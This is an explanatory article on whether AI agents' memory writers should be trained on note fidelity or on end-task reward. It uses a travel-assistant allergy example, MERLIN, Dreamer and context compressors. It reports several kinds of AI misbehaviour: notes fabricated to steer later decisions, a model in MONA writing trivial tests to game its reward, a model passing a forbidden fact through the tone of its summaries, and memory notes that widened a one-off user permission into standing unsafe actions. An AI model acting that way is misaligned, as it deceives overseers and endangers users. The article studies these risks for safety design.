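# Training AI Memory Writers on Fidelity Instead of Task Reward

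## Memory writers, readers and the signals that train them

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps, such as searching the web, editing code or making a booking. Many agents keep a memory outside the model, such as a file of notes, a database or a running summary. One component, the memory writer, turns conversations and observations into stored memory, and another, the reader, uses that memory to act or answer. Developers can train the writer on the outcome of the whole task, or they can leave the outcome out of its training and score each memory by itself, for instance by checking it against the conversation it came from. Scoring each memory by itself gives the writer quicker and clearer feedback and removes one reason for it to learn to steer later decisions, but it gives up the most direct measure of whether the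 memory was useful.

### Why agents keep written memory

A language model works on a context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a session ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless another part of the system puts the text back into the window next time. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace the interest in memory to these fixed windows and to models' weak ability to carry information from one interaction to the next.

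Context windows have grown a great deal, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now accepts one million tokens, according to The News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. But a model that accepts a long text may not use it well. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on retrieval, reasoning, code and other work at lengths from 8,000 tokens upwards. Extending the tested range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 in its non-reasoning mode lost 60.5%. Part of the fall comes from windows that were too short, because the testers cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window.

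Length may not be the main reason models fail to look up facts in long contexts. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) gave five small open models a single fact to find and varied the text around it. Neutral filler barely affected four of the five models. When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format as the fact, some of which gave a different value for the same item, one model's accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Liu tested only small models on one synthetic task, and larger models may do better. Still, long chat histories contain many such conflicts (a traveller who changes hotels three times leaves three old hotel names in the history), and Liu's remedy is to resolve them before the text reaches the model, which is a memory writer's job.

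*MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark of tasks whose later sessions depend on earlier ones, reports low success rates for the leading memory methods of early 2026. Companies still run memory systems at scale. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that synthesises a memory from a ChatGPT user's past chats. OpenAI built it for hundreds of millions of users and for histories that span years.

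### A nut allergy from session 1 to session 9

Suppose a traveller talks to a travel assistant nine times over a year. In session 1, while choosing flights, the traveller mentions a severe nut allergy, a preference for window seats, a dislike of early departures and a sister who usually comes along. In session 9, the traveller asks for a dinner reservation in Lisbon without mentioning the allergy again. The benchmark *DyadMem* (2026) contains a similar case, in which the stored memories include a user's seafood allergy and a conference dinner at a restaurant that serves mostly fish.

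*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a report on a memory writer built at Tencent, divides a memory system into a writer, a retriever and a reader. A memory store sits between the writer and the retriever.

After session 1, the writer reads the conversation and produces an entry such as "severe nut allergy". The entry goes into the store, and the writer may later merge, correct or delete it. An allergy entry should stay as it is, but some entries go out of date. In OpenAI's example, a planned trip to Singapore in July has to become a past trip once July is over.

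In session 9 the retriever selects the entries that the reader will see. Many retrievers rank entries by their similarity to the current request, and "dinner in Lisbon" is more similar to an old entry about a Lisbon hotel than to one about nuts. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, says that the hard part with large stores is returning the most useful records, which need not be the most similar. The reader then receives the request and the selected entries, picks a restaurant and, if all has gone well, asks the kitchen about nuts.

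Du writes the whole loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory at step $t$ and $x_t$ is the current input. The retriever $\mathcal{R}$ selects from the memory, and the reader $\pi$ chooses the action $a_t$ from the input, the selection and the current goals $g_t$. The writer $\mathcal{U}$ then produces the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward-like signal $r_t$. Because memory affects actions, which in turn affect what is written next, one bad write can do damage for many steps.

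A mistake at any stage can produce the same bad dinner, but the writer's omissions are the hardest to repair. A better query might still find an allergy entry that the retriever missed, but if the writer never stored the allergy and the system has discarded the conversation, no later component can recover it. The writer must choose what to keep before anyone knows what session 9 will need, which Shen and Li (2026) call write-time compression in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*. Read-time compression keeps the full record and condenses it once the question is known, so the system doesn't have to guess what will matter, but it must store and search everything.

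The risk is greater when the writer keeps one short summary and rewrites it after every session. The allergy must then survive seven further rewrites, after sessions 2 to 8. If each rewrite independently had a 90% chance of keeping it, it would have about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of reaching session 9. Du describes the same drift in agents that summarise their own summaries, where details such as rare but critical instructions tend to vanish.

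### What the two signals would score

Training a writer means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what a neural network does. For each weight, a gradient gives the direction and rate at which a score would change if that weight increased slightly. Training software computes the gradient by working backwards from the score through every calculation that produced it, then adjusts the weights to improve the score. If the memory is a list of numbers, this backward calculation can run from the reader's result into the writer, unless the developers block it with a stopped gradient. If the memory is text, the choice of each word interrupts the calculation, so developers usually use reinforcement learning instead.

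In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The aim is usually to maximise the sum of present and future rewards, often with later rewards discounted. Training can therefore reinforce an action because of something that happens many steps later.

An end-task reward is a training signal computed from the outcome of the whole task, after the reader has acted. A local fidelity objective compares a memory with its source, or with a label fixed in advance, and does not depend on what the reader later does. For the travel assistant, suppose the end-task reward is 1 if the Lisbon dinner goes ahead and the traveller rates it well, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the local score is the share of the four facts from session 1 that a checker can find in the note, minus a quarter for each invented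 claim, with a floor of zero. Four possible notes would then score as follows.

| Note after session 1 | Local fidelity score | End-task reward in session 9 |
|---|---|---|
| All four facts | 1.00 | 1, if the retriever and reader do their part |
| Everything except the allergy | 0.75 | 0, unless the restaurant happens to be safe |
| Only the allergy | 0.25 | 1, if the retriever and reader do their part |
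| "Always eats at the hotel restaurant" | 0 | 1, if hotel bookings reliably earn good ratings |

The local score ranks the note without the allergy far above the note with only the allergy, although the second is more useful for this dinner. A developer could give medical facts more weight, but would have to set the weights before seeing session 9. The end-task reward ranks those two notes correctly, but it also gives full marks to a fabrication about hotel restaurants, because the fabrication leads the reader to an easy booking and a satisfied customer. Writing such a note is outcome-steering, which means choosing what to store, omit or emphasise in a way that pushes later decisions toward particular results.

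### Two reasons to separate the writer from the outcome

The engineering reason is that a reward arriving in session 9 contains very little information about session 1. Credit assignment is the task of tracing a result back to the actions behind it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, puts agent runs at ten to more than a hundred turns and describes credit assignment as the central bottleneck in training on them. Fei and colleagues describe how it goes wrong for memory. If training gives the final score to every write, a good dinner reinforces the allergy entry along with any clutter the writer stored that year, and a bad dinner penalises the allergy entry even when the retriever was at fault. When the writer and reader are trained together (end-to-end training), the reward can also rise because the reader improved, while the memory stays as patchy as before.

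Often the outcome gives no guidance. Common reinforcement-learning methods sample several attempts and reinforce those that score above the group's average, so a group with identical scores provides no training signal. Shen and Li found a version of this problem when they trained one variant of their writer on the final results of text-based cooking games. In the first round of training, all six candidate memories led to the same result at 76% of the points where the writer had to produce a memory.

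*Memory-R2* (2026) focuses on another difficulty in comparing attempts. Two attempts that store different things in session 1 start session 2 with different memories, and by session 5 their writes can no longer be compared fairly. *Memory-R2* restarts several attempts from one shared intermediate memory, so that each session gets a fair comparison, and still trains on the long-run result. It beat earlier trained memory agents on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. This result weakens the engineering case for fully separating the writer's training from the end-task reward. Slow, imprecise feedback is a reason to make feedback denser and earlier, which developers can do while keeping that reward.

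The safety reason is that rewarding a memory writer for later outcomes also rewards it for influencing them, honestly or not. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in multi-step agents, though not in memory writers specifically. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests covered their correctness but not how thoroughly they checked the code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code passed easily, and its measured reward rose while its score on proper held-out tests stayed low. The tests resembled a memory note in that the model wrote them in an early step and its success in a later step depended on them.

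Their remedy scores each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future, and never on what happened next. With that change, the model wrote honest tests and did better on the held-out ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that an agent trained this way will not discover good strategies that its overseer cannot foresee. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. A local fidelity objective is even stricter, because it also drops the overseer's forecast of usefulness.

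### Causal channels and incentives

The writer has a causal channel to session 9 whatever signal trained it. The allergy note should change which restaurant the reader books, and a memory that never affected a later decision would be worthless. Training creates an incentive to influence later events when the writer could have scored higher by making them go one way rather than another, because it then favours notes with that effect (the formal version is a control incentive). Local fidelity objectives aim to remove this incentive while leaving the channel open.

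A toy example in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) shows that an agent can take account of something without having a reason to change it. A person stands on a short path, and the agent can either take a longer path or shove the person into the river and take the short one. An agent trained on ordinary reward shoves the person. The paper's alternative objective gives no credit for gains that come from moving the person, so an agent trained on it takes the longer path. It still takes account of where the person is, but has no reason to move them.

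Removing an incentive does not make memory notes harmless. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), language models did 20 kinds of low-stakes coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, and the model wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a simulated high-stakes task. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in under 1% of episodes. With notes, the rates across the test sets were 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus. Nothing in the chores had requested or rewarded the unsafe actions. Most notes had turned a one-off permission into a standing rule. Across five models, 93% of 599 notes were rated broader in scope than the user's instruction.

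A good fidelity check might catch many of those overbroad notes, but it would not prevent every unsafe action. Raw transcripts of the same chores, which are as faithful as a memory can be, also raised the unsafe rate, to between 10% and 60%, because the reader inferred a broader rule from an accurate record. In the travel case, an accurate record that the traveller said "just book it" about a train in session 3 could still lead the reader to reserve a table in session 9 without asking the kitchen about nuts. Liang and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained, so their results concern the channel and do not show what an end-task reward would add to it.

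Whether to train the writer without the end-task reward then depends on two questions. The first is how much less useful a system becomes on long tasks if its writer never learns from their outcomes. The second is whether outcome-steering can return by another route, such as the fidelity score, weights that the writer shares with the reader, or developers who choose among trained writers by their task results.

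## How the writer's training is cut off from the task reward

### Two updates for the same note

Let $h$ be the history that the writer has seen, such as the conversation in session 1, and let $m$ be the note it produces. A writer with weights $\theta$ gives every possible note a probability $p_\theta(m \mid h)$. Under reinforcement learning, end-to-end and local training can use the same weight update and differ only in the number that multiplies it:

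$$\Delta\theta_{\text{end-to-end}} \;\propto\; R \;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m \mid h)$$

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{local}} \;\propto\; F(m, s)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m \mid h)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make this note more likely. $R$ is the reader's return, the sum of the rewards that arrive after the reader has used the note. $F(m, s)$ is the note's local fidelity score against its source or label $s$.

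In practice the multiplier is usually a note's score minus the average for its group. Suppose the writer samples each of the four notes from the travel example once, and only the note without the allergy leads to a bad dinner. The average local score is 0.5 and the average end-task reward is 0.75, which gives these multipliers:

| Note after session 1 | Local update | End-to-end update |
|---|---|---|
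| All four facts | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Everything except the allergy | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Only the allergy | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| "Always eats at the hotel restaurant" | −0.50 | +0.25 |

End-to-end training reinforces the fabricated note exactly as strongly as the complete one. Local training discourages the fabricated note more than any other, but it also makes the note that omits the allergy more likely.

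If the memory is a list of numbers, developers cut the writer off from the task reward by giving it its own loss and stopping the gradient where the reader takes in the memory.

### The arrow that disappears

A causal influence diagram shows what a decision can affect and which of those effects count towards its score. Under end-to-end training, the diagram for the writer contains this chain:

$$\text{note} \rightarrow \text{reader's action} \rightarrow \text{outcome} \rightarrow \text{writer's score}$$

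Local training removes the last arrow and leaves the others in place.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this picture into a test for what they call an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. Take a decision $D$ that earns the best possible expected score. Pick a variable $X$, and give it the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while the original decision keeps all its other effects. If the expected score changes, and does so for every optimal way of deciding, there is a control incentive on $X$:

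$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}^D\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \text{pa}^D\,]$$

Here $U$ is the score, $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy and $\text{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before deciding. For the travel assistant, let $X$ be the restaurant. Suppose the note stays complete, but the restaurant is replaced with the one the reader would have booked from the note without the allergy. The end-task reward drops from 1 to 0 while the fidelity score stays at 1.00, so an end-to-end writer has a control incentive on the restaurant and a local writer does not.

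Usually nobody has to calculate these expectations. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the score. Without such a chain, there can be no incentive, whatever the numbers are. The presence of a chain shows only that the incentive is possible, not how strong it is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its formal definition of intention, an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome lies on such a chain from its decision to its score.

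The test has two gaps that matter for memory. It ignores side effects, so every top-scoring note might push the reader towards the same restaurant even when there is no control incentive. It also relies on a correct diagram. If the person who grades the session 1 note has already read the review of the dinner, the missing arrow belongs in the diagram, even though the developers still call the score "fidelity".

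Farquhar and colleagues applied the path rule to MONA, their method of training each step on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that when an agent chooses an action under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from that action to the end of the task. Under MONA, it has one only on the state the action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

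The proof follows the arrows from an action to the next state, then through later states to a reward many steps away. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts that reward in the action's score, so the incentive is possible at every step along the way. MONA leaves later rewards out of the score. The action still affects later states, but those effects no longer change its score. For a memory writer, these later states include the reader's choices and the dinner.

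The theorem does not protect the approval itself from manipulation, since an agent can still gain by making its overseer think well of an action. A local writer likewise has an incentive to influence whatever checks its notes. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that removing an incentive does not guarantee how an agent will behave. It may stumble on a harmful plan because the first step happens to score well, or it may carry over habits from earlier training.

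The result also depends on scoring each step separately. If a developer rewards the writer for the sum of its fidelity scores over all nine sessions, the session 1 note can affect that reward through later scores, because it can change how the reader talks in session 2 and so how hard that session is to summarise. The writer could then gain by steering the traveller towards short, simple conversations, even though its reward doesn't include the dinner. To prevent this, the developer has to train the writer on each note using only that note's own score.

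### MERLIN, an early full example

*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) describes MERLIN (the Memory, RL, and Inference Network), an agent whose memory writer is cut off from the task reward during training. MERLIN moves through simulated 3D rooms and sees only what is in front of it, so it has to remember what it saw elsewhere. Its writer is a network called the memory-based predictor, and its reader is the policy, the network that chooses actions.

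At each step, the predictor uses its memory and past actions to forecast the next state. This forecast, called the prior, is a probability distribution over a list of 200 numbers. It then receives an observation of about 10,000 numbers, made up of a camera image, the agent's velocity, its last action and reward, and, in some tasks, a text instruction. The predictor uses the observation to correct the forecast into a second distribution, the posterior, and draws the state $z_t$ from it.

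The system stored the state in a row of the memory matrix. In the 3D tasks the matrix had 1,350 rows, enough for 90 seconds at 15 steps a second. The system later added a weighted sum of the states that followed to each row, with later states counting less, so a memory of a doorway could also hold information about the goal behind it.

The predictor's loss at each step has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(o_t, R_t \mid z_t) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,\text{posterior}\;\|\;\text{prior}\,\big]$$

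The first part measures how well a set of decoder networks can rebuild the observation $o_t$ from the compressed state. It also includes a prediction of the return $R_t$, discussed below. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises the predictor when the observation requires a large correction to the forecast.

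The policy receives $z_t$ and can read rows of the matrix but can't write to them. It learns from reward in the ordinary way. Wayne and colleagues stopped the gradient between $z_t$ and the policy, and gave the policy and the memory-writing network separate weights and separate optimisers, the routines that adjust the weights. Reward could therefore change how the policy used a memory, but no policy gradient reached the network that wrote it.

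Two agents trained end to end served as baselines for MERLIN. RL-LSTM had only a recurrent network, which carries a running internal state from step to step, while RL-MEM also had an external memory matrix. One test was the children's card game in which players turn over two cards at a time to find pairs. The agents had 24 moves to find eight pairs on a four-by-four grid. MERLIN found an optimal strategy, but neither end-to-end agent solved the game. A short training window can't explain the failure, because in this game the gradient covered the entire episode.

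In the navigation tests, the agent had 90 seconds to reach a goal in an unfamiliar maze as often as possible, and each visit sent it to a random starting point. These are the average numbers of visits:

| Maze | MERLIN | RL-MEM | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 24 | 31 |
| No skyline to steer by | 29 | 24 | 29 |
| Large | 24 | 11 | 19 |
| Doors that open and close | 32 | 19 | 24 |

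RL-LSTM had the same four averages as RL-MEM, so adding a memory matrix trained only on reward did not improve them. In the large maze, only MERLIN got faster at returning to the goal with each visit.

These comparisons show the value of the prediction loss, but they don't isolate the effect of blocking the policy's gradient. Wayne and colleagues added the block to find out whether a memory system needs gradients from later decisions. When they removed it and let the policy's loss reach the writer, performance on the standard maze did not obviously change, and they concluded that MERLIN did not need those gradients. This was a limited test, because MERLIN's gradients in the 3D tasks covered only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds. If the researchers kept that window, even an unblocked gradient could not have linked a goal visit to a memory stored a minute earlier. Widening RL-MEM's window tenfold improved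 its results on several tasks, but it still did not match MERLIN.

### Telling the writer about reward without paying for it

MERLIN's writer did learn something about reward. One of its decoders predicted the return $R_t$ from the state, and the prediction error sent gradients back into the writer. The main part of that error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(R_t - \hat{R}_t)^2$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the prediction. In the policy's update the return is a multiplier, so a higher return means a stronger push. In the writer's loss it is a target. A return of 0 predicted as 0 earns the writer exactly as good a score as a return of 10 predicted as 10. The writer has to store whatever helps to forecast reward, but gets no credit for raising it.

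The causal diagram gives more reason for concern than the formula because it shows a complete path from the writer's output to its loss. A stored state affects the policy's actions, the actions affect the return, and the return enters the writer's loss. In principle, the writer could lower its loss by making returns easier to predict, for instance by making the agent fail every time.

MERLIN's training does not follow that chain, because the software treats each observed return as a fixed number and the stopped gradient blocks the route through the policy. A text writer trained by reinforcement learning on the same prediction error would lack that protection, so its training would reinforce any note that made results predictable, whether those results were good or bad. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar risk in a content recommender, which might show people posts that stir strong emotions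 because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

Return prediction was also necessary for good results. Wayne and colleagues varied its weight in the loss from 0.1 to 1,000. Performance was roughly level across a middle range and fell sharply at both ends. With too little weight, the states lost information about reward, and with too much, they lost the other sensory information. Low weights gave the clearest reconstructed images, but the agent with the clearest images did not perform best. Removing the return decoder hurt MERLIN's learning or its final performance in every task they tested, and so did keeping only the return decoder.

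The researchers also checked which parts of the camera image affected the predicted return. In the normal agent, these were the pixels around the goal object. In an agent whose return errors could not reach the writer, the prediction did not depend on those pixels in particular. A writer with limited space seems to need some indication of what matters, which faithful copying alone didn't provide.

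### What later agents kept and changed

In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues simplified MERLIN into the Reconstructive Memory Agent. They kept the reconstruction and value prediction but removed the gradient block, and trained the whole agent on one summed loss. In one task, the agent saw a coloured square, collected apples for 30 seconds and then had to pick the matching square from four. The agent learned the task, and a version with the same kind of memory but no reconstruction loss did worse, so reconstruction helped even when the task reward also trained the writer.

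Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained an agent by reinforcement learning alone, with no reconstruction. The agent used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds where 100 marks human performance, it reached 117.6 after 10 billion steps, while MERLIN had reached 115.2 after 100 billion. The two agents used different learning algorithms, and Parisotto and colleagues caution that their learning curves are not directly comparable. Even so, the result undercuts Wayne and colleagues' view that learning what to store from reward alone takes prohibitive amounts of training, since a better architecture provided much of the benefit that had come from the separate loss in 2018.

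The Dreamer family of agents, which learn a model of their environment and then practise inside it, kept this separation. The model's internal state serves as a memory. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) holds the model fixed while the action-choosing network learns, so that network's gradients never alter what the model represents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) again trains the model to reconstruct its inputs and predict rewards, and *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on that method. *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) blocks gradients in both directions, but the policy (the reader) can still influence the model (the writer) because the model learns from data that the current policy collects.

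Other variants changed what the model predicts. *MuDreamer* (2024) stops the reconstruction gradient instead, and learns its states by predicting rewards, values, past actions and whether the episode will continue. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) predicts the model's own next internal representation rather than reconstructing the input. Blocking the policy gradient therefore still allows very different losses, from reconstructing the input to predicting reward.

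### Four grades of separation

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on real outcomes. At one end an overseer merely predicts whether a step will help, and at the other the overseer plays out the whole task and rewards the result. They expect measured reward to rise and safety to fall along the way. The same idea gives four grades for memory writers:

| Grade | How the session 1 note gets its score | Can the reader affect the score? |
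|---|---|---|
| Source-scored | A checker compares it with the session 1 conversation | No |
| Label-scored | A checker compares it with a model note or labels written in advance | No, provided the labels really were fixed beforehand |
| Frozen-reader | A reader with fixed weights uses it, and the result becomes the score | Yes, but the reader does not adapt to the writer |
| Joint | The writer and reader both learn from the finished task | Yes, and the two can adapt to each other |

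The reader's behaviour does not affect the writer's score in source-scored and label-scored training, but it does in the other two methods. Freezing the reader prevents the pair from developing a private code, but the writer can still learn the fixed reader's habits. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, a model learned to pass a forbidden fact to a frozen decision-maker through the tone of its summaries.

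Labels need checking too, because they can reflect outcomes. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked with their original opinions. If it was trained on users whose opinions had already been shifted by earlier posts, the labels include the effect that the designers wanted to exclude. Example notes have the same weakness if their writers chose them because they had led to good dinners.

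Real systems do not always fit one row. MERLIN's writer would be source-scored if it had no return decoder. The decoder adds a loss term that compares the state with a label, but that label is the return the agent has just earned, so nobody fixed it in advance. MERLIN is still well short of joint training because of its stopped gradient. The Reconstructive Memory Agent is joint, even though it has a reconstruction loss.

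### Placing a system

Three questions are usually enough to classify a new design, and the answers are often in its training code even when the description is vague.

1. **What enters the writer's loss?** Trace every term back to its cause, including the origin of any labels. A term that depends on what the reader did brings the outcome back in. So does a sum that credits a note with the scores of later notes.
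2. **Which weights do the writer and reader share?** A stopped gradient separates them only if their weights are separate. Parisotto and colleagues' agent blocks gradients into its stored past states, but the same layers produce and read those states, so reward still trains the writer.
3. **Who picks the checkpoint?** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Developers who keep the copy with the best task results, or who tune a setting such as MERLIN's return weight that way, let the end-task reward choose the writer even though it never entered the loss.

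## Writers trained to reconstruct or predict their input

The most direct way to score a memory against its source is to try to rebuild the source from it. MERLIN's writer learned partly this way from camera images, and writers that compress text use the same idea. One network turns a long passage into a few vectors (lists of numbers), another tries to regenerate the passage from them, and the error trains the first network. This training needs no human labels or finished tasks, so developers can use as much text as they can collect. But the score rewards keeping everything, and when space runs short, the details that improve it most may not be the ones the reader needs.

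### Turning 512 tokens into 128 vectors

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network that compresses an input and a decoder network that rebuilds it. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023) built one from Llama, an open language model, in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*. Their standard version compresses up to 512 tokens into 128 vectors, which they call memory slots.

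1. The encoder is the language model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change while the original weights stay fixed. The extra weights add about 1% to the model's size.
2. The software appends 128 placeholder tokens to the passage. The encoder processes them last, so they can draw on everything before them, and its outputs at those positions become the memory slots.
3. The original language model, with no adapter, acts as the decoder. It receives the slots and a marker that asks for reconstruction, but never sees the passage.
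4. The decoder gives a probability to each token of the passage in turn. Training adjusts the encoder to raise the probabilities of the correct tokens.

For a passage $w_1, \dots, w_L$ and slots $m$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(w_i \mid m,\ w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The decoder's weights never change, so the encoder has to produce vectors that an ordinary copy of the model can use, and that copy can later serve as the reader. Ge and colleagues also trained the encoder on continuation, in which the decoder uses the slots to predict the text that follows the passage. Continuation is still a local objective, because the reader's actions can't change the text being predicted. Giving the two losses roughly equal weight worked best.

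The decoder reproduced ordinary passages of up to 300 tokens from the slots almost perfectly, and at 500 tokens it typically got about the first 300 words right before its first error. Many errors were paraphrases, such as "The experimental evidence proves" for "The results prove". Ordinary 512-token passages scored 99.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original from 0 to 100, but random tokens scored 0.2. The decoder can predict much of an ordinary passage, so the slots need to supply only the rest. A booking code or an unusual drug name is closer to random text.

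After this pretraining, Ge and colleagues trained the encoder on 240,000 questions and instructions about passages, with answers written by GPT-4. They then asked GPT-4 to compare answers based on the slots with answers based on the full passage. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the reader, answers based on the full passage won 45.4% of the comparisons, answers based on the slots won 19.6%, and the rest were tied. Fourfold compression therefore made the answers noticeably worse, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect.

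Later compressors kept most of this training method. *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (2026) gives reconstruction and continuation equal weight, and *Data Distribution Matters* (2026) trains the encoder on reconstruction alone against a fixed decoder. *NextMem* (2026) adapts the method to agents' factual memories. Its encoder produces the vectors one at a time, feeding each back in before making the next. Its decoder can turn them back into text, which also lets developers inspect what the memory holds. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) trains a temporary adapter for one document, partly on the instruction to repeat the document. The system then discards the adapter and keeps the compressed memory for use with the original model.

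### Memory layers that train while they read

Another group of designs stores memory in a network's weights and changes those weights as the text goes by. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, describe the usual version, key-value binding. The layer computes two vectors from each token: a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which is the content filed under it. A small network $g$ with weights $W$ tries to predict the value from the key. Its loss at step $t$ is

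$$\ell_t(W_{t-1}) = \lVert\, g(\theta_K x_t;\, W_{t-1}) - \theta_V x_t \,\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token, and the matrices $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ turn it into a key and a value. The layer then writes to memory by taking one gradient step, $W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. To read, the model passes a query vector through $g$ and uses the output. Ordinary attention stores every key and value, so its storage grows with the text, but this memory stays the same size. Titans and several other recent designs use a similar objective.

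The recall loss is local, since each update depends only on the current token and the existing memory. But before deployment, developers train the matrices that define the keys and values with the rest of the model on next-token prediction. This end-to-end training determines what the local updates store, so that the resulting memory helps the whole network.

Tandon and colleagues removed the separate recall loss from each layer and instead update the model's memory weights on the whole network's error in predicting the next token. They call this end-to-end because the model trains on the same loss that they test it on. This loss is still not an end-task reward, because the next token of an existing text does not depend on what anyone does with the memory, although the memory can influence text that the model generates itself.

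### Spending one bit on two quantities

A writer trained to reconstruct its input can store the wrong information even when it optimizes that objective perfectly. Suppose a source consists of two independent Gaussian quantities with variances of 9 and 1. The memory holds one bit, and the task needs only the quantity with variance 1.

Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, gives the smallest average squared error $D$ that $R$ bits can achieve for a Gaussian quantity with variance $\sigma^2$:

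$$D(R) = \sigma^2\, 2^{-2R}$$

Each bit cuts the error to a quarter. (This is a limit that a coder can approach by compressing many samples together.) The writer can spend its bit in two obvious ways:

| Where the bit goes | Error on the first | Error on the second | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quantity | 9/4 = 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Second quantity | 9 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 9.25 |

The best reconstructor uses the whole bit for the first quantity because that reduces total error the most. A task-aware writer uses it for the second quantity, and its task error is a quarter of the reconstructor's.

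For any number of independent Gaussian quantities, the best allocation sets a common error level $\lambda$:

$$D_i = \min(\lambda, \sigma_i^2), \qquad R_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lambda}\right)$$

The writer reduces the error on every quantity with a variance above $\lambda$ to $\lambda$, gives no bits to the others, and chooses $\lambda$ so that the total number of bits equals the budget. With a budget of one bit, $\lambda$ is 2.25, which is above the second quantity's variance of 1, so the second quantity gets no bits. It gets some only when the budget exceeds about 1.58 bits, the point at which the error on the first quantity has also fallen to 1.

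A developer who knows that the second quantity matters can give its error more weight. Weights up to 2.25 do not change the allocation, weights between 2.25 and 36 split the bit between the two quantities, and only a weight of 36 or more moves the whole bit to the second. Mild emphasis on important facts may therefore have no effect on a writer that is short of space.

Text compressors minimise log loss instead of squared error, so what they keep depends on predictability rather than variance. Leaving out a token that the decoder would guess anyway does not raise the loss. In the travel example, "severe nut allergy" might take up four tokens of a 500-token conversation. The loss weights each token by how surprising it is, so a rambling story about a delayed train could easily outweigh the allergy.

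DreamerV2, the image-based agent in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, matched or beat earlier agents on most Atari games but did worse on Video Pinball. Its developers suspect the reconstruction loss is the cause, because the ball occupies a single pixel and leaving it out barely changes the image error. *FOCUS*, a study of robots that handle objects, found that Dreamer often reconstructed small, low-contrast objects as blurry shapes, and that modelling each object separately made them clear.

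A memory can also preserve a text perfectly and still be harder for the reader to reason with than the text itself. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) compressed the opening of a text into vectors and gave models multiple-choice questions based on it. Accuracy fell across model families when the vectors replaced the text. The drop was just as large when the model could reconstruct the text perfectly from the vectors, so missing information could not explain it.

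### Where prediction beats reconstruction

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors*, tested whether text compressors need reconstruction. Their method, SAC, divides each passage into equal chunks and uses the middle token of each chunk as an anchor, rather than adding placeholder tokens. The anchors gather information from the text on both sides, and the reader receives only their keys and values.

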